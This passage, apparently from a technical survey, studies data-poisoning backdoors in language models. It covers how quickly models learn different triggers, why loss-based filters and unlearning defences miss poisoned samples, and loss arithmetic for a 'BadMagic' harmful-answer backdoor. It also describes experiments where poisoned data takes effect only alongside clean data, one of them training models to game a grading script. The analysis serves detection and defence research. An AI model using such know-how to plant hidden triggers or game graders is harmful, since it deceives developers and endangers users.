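Models seem to learn inserted-sentence triggers early. At each learning rate in Zhu et al.'s table, the inserted-sentence attack succeeded more often than the Bible-style attack after the same number of epochs. He et al. found that discarding the samples with the highest confidence scores cut the sentence attack's success rate to 4.1% on SST-2, so the model must have fitted nearly all of the poisoned samples with very high confidence.

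In Zhu and colleagues' most restricted setting, with a layer of one unit, the attack using single rare words succeeded 11.62% of the time and the sentence attack 42.21%. He and colleagues' BERT without a backdoor assigned 7.0% of texts with inserted words and 2.4% of texts with an inserted sentence to the target class. The restricted model had therefore hardly learned the words but had partly learned the sentence. One likely reason is that the word attack uses several different words, so each appears in only a fraction of the poisoned samples. The inserted sentence is the same every time and contains several words the model can recognise.

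Repeating the trigger within a sample also makes the attack more successful. Yang and colleagues inserted "bb" into 1% of the descriptions used to train CodeT5 to write code. At the end of training, the attack success rate was 58.18% with one copy per description and 85.45% with three.

The model appears to learn synonym triggers late on SST-2. When He and colleagues discarded the samples the model fitted most confidently, the synonym attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time. They suggest that the model needs longer to link this trigger to its label. The 95.6% falls between the success rates from separate runs with 5% poisoning (94.2%) and 10% poisoning (96.5%), so the filtering may have missed between a quarter and a half of the poisoned samples. On QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the attack's success fell to 48.8%. Even 1% poisoning gives 95.1% there, so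 the filtering had probably removed nearly all of the poisoned samples. The same kind of trigger can evidently be harder to learn on one dataset than on another.

The success of syntactic and style triggers is hard to interpret because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. In experiments by He and colleagues, a clean model assigned 56.5% of syntactically rewritten tweets to the target class in OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets. Changes in meaning could also explain part of the 42% to 62% success rate that Zhu and colleagues found for Bible-style rewriting in weakly trained models. On AG News, however, the syntactic attack kept much of its success even with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes news articles so much that the trigger becomes easy to learn.

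As with images, an attack's final success rate is a poor guide to how early the model learns the trigger. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), word and sentence attacks on BERT reached 100% success on all three datasets, while style attacks reached between 71.55% and 84.47%. The paper also proves that an upper bound on the loss for unseen triggered sentences falls as the trigger becomes more frequent in the training data. The bound applies to a trained model, so it doesn't predict which trigger the model learns first.

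Li et al.'s defence, which makes a model unlearn its lowest-loss samples, gives no consistent order either. The table shows the attack success that remained after He et al. applied it to BERT with 20% poisoning.

| Dataset | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| OLID | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| AG News | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
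| QNLI | 0.0% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

On SST-2 the defence removed the inserted triggers but missed the others, and on AG News it did the opposite. Some of the failures may come from the unlearning step. But a synonym attack on QNLI at a 1% poisoning rate still succeeded 93.9% of the time, which He et al. attribute to the isolation step picking the wrong samples.

### Loss averaged over a response

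A generative model predicts a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss on a response of T tokens is usually the average

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₖ the k-th token of the response. During training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Once a response has begun in a particular way, much of the rest may be predictable without the trigger.

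*On the Privacy of LLMs* describes a typical attack on a model trained to refuse harmful requests. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) pairs 400 ordinary harmful requests with refusals, and 400 containing the word "BadMagic" with harmful answers. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and only the first depends on whether the model refuses or complies. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 and has an average loss of 0.30 on the other 49, the loss on the response is

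(4.61 + 49 × 0.30) / 50 = 0.39.

When the model learns the trigger and gives the first token a probability of 0.95, the backdoor goes from absent to reliable, but the loss falls only to 0.30 because most of it comes from the wording of the answer. Refusals are also much more uniform than answers. If their average loss is 0.10, the gap is −0.20 even after the model has learned the trigger.

With a fixed malicious output, the bias is in the opposite direction. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions, and every poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click a link. Suppose every answer has five tokens with a loss of 1.5 each, after which a clean response ends and a poisoned one continues with a 12-token suffix. Suppose also that the model has memorised the suffix but has not learned what triggers it. At a 10% poisoning rate, it gives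 the start of the suffix a probability of 0.1 after every answer.

| Response | Answer | Deciding token | Rest of suffix | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 6 tokens | 7.50 | 0.11 | – | 1.27 |
| Poisoned, 17 tokens | 7.50 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The loss gap is already 0.68 when the model ignores the trigger completely, and it grows to about 0.8 if the model learns the trigger perfectly. The difference would be clear only in the loss on the deciding token, which would drop from 2.30 to almost zero.

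No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published separate loss curves for poisoned and clean responses. Zhao and colleagues measured gradients instead, before any fine-tuning. For the layer that produces the model's output, the gradient of one sample is

Σ (pₖ − eₖ) hₖᵀ,

where pₖ holds the predicted probabilities, eₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₖ is the model's internal state at that position. They found that the gradients of poisoned samples spread over more independent directions, which they measured by an entropy between 0 and 1.

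Response length could produce part of this result. Each token adds at most one independent direction to the sum. The measure uses 16 directions, so if the loss counts only response tokens, the entropy of a three-token response can't exceed ln 3 / ln 16 = 0.40. A response needs at least seven tokens to reach 0.7, Zhao and colleagues' fallback threshold. Their suffix adds many tokens to answers that are often short. The measurement is useful for finding this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that the model learns the poisoned samples sooner.

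Attack success in fine-tuned chat models depends mainly on how many poisoned samples the model has trained on, and much less on their share of the data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which fits an account based on exposures. Those experiments, like the "BadMagic" attack, included one harmful request without the trigger for every harmful request with it, and these matched clean samples turn out to be important.

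### When poisoned samples need clean ones

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poisoned samples create a backdoor only when mixed with clean samples. In one experiment, they instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

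Longer training doesn't explain the effect. The model still gave no German answers when Clarke and colleagues trained it on the poisoned lists alone for as many updates as they used for the mixture. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from all the prompts.

The effect also occurred with visible responses. After training only on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name, the model rarely answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. When 20,000 examples of other users getting current bird names were added, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. In a third experiment, the poisoned samples showed the model gaming a grading script when instructed to. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned after training on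 poisoned samples alone, compared with 15.7% when poisoned samples made up 20% of the training mixture.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows most clearly what this means for loss. Clarke and colleagues first trained a small network on all ten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Two rules fit this data equally well:

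- anything with the patch is a 7
- any digit from 0 to 4 is a 7.

The network seems to have relied mostly on the second rule. It classified nearly all patched test images of 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch meant the second rule no longer worked, and the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

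Clarke and colleagues report predictions rather than training losses. But in both cases the network almost always gave patched images of the digits 0 to 4 the attacker's label, so its loss on the poisoned samples was probably low. A low loss on poisoned samples can therefore mean that the network has learned some other feature they share.

They explain the effect with a regression model that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. Training penalises large changes to either. The task is a much stronger signal than a name, so a smaller change to its weight fits the data, and with poisoned samples alone the model credits the task. Clean samples of the same task rule that out. The share of the trait that the trigger then evokes is

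L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty resists crediting the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned samples give L = 0.03 on their own. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while unrelated samples (q = 0) leave it at 0.03.

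The experiments broadly agree. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. Very large amounts of clean data can weaken the backdoor again, which the formula doesn't predict. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, this happened once batches averaged less than one poisoned sample.

In a standard dirty-label attack on a whole dataset, a model is less likely to learn the attacker's label for inputs without the trigger, because the clean samples pair similar inputs with their correct labels. In CIFAR-10, for example, thousands of frogs labelled "frog" keep a network from classifying all frogs as birds when the poisoned frogs are labelled "bird". The risk is greater when the poisoned samples share a task, topic or response format that few clean samples have, or when someone trains a model on a suspicious subset alone to see whether it is harmful.

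A direct check is to remove the trigger from each poisoned sample, keep the attacker's label or response, and compute

trigger effect = loss without the trigger − loss with the trigger.

If removing the trigger from a poisoned sample raises a model's loss from 0.05 to 4, the model was relying on the trigger. A rise to only 0.06 would mean that something else was causing the model to produce the attacker's output. For generated text, comparing the loss on only the deciding token would keep the rest of the response from hiding the difference.
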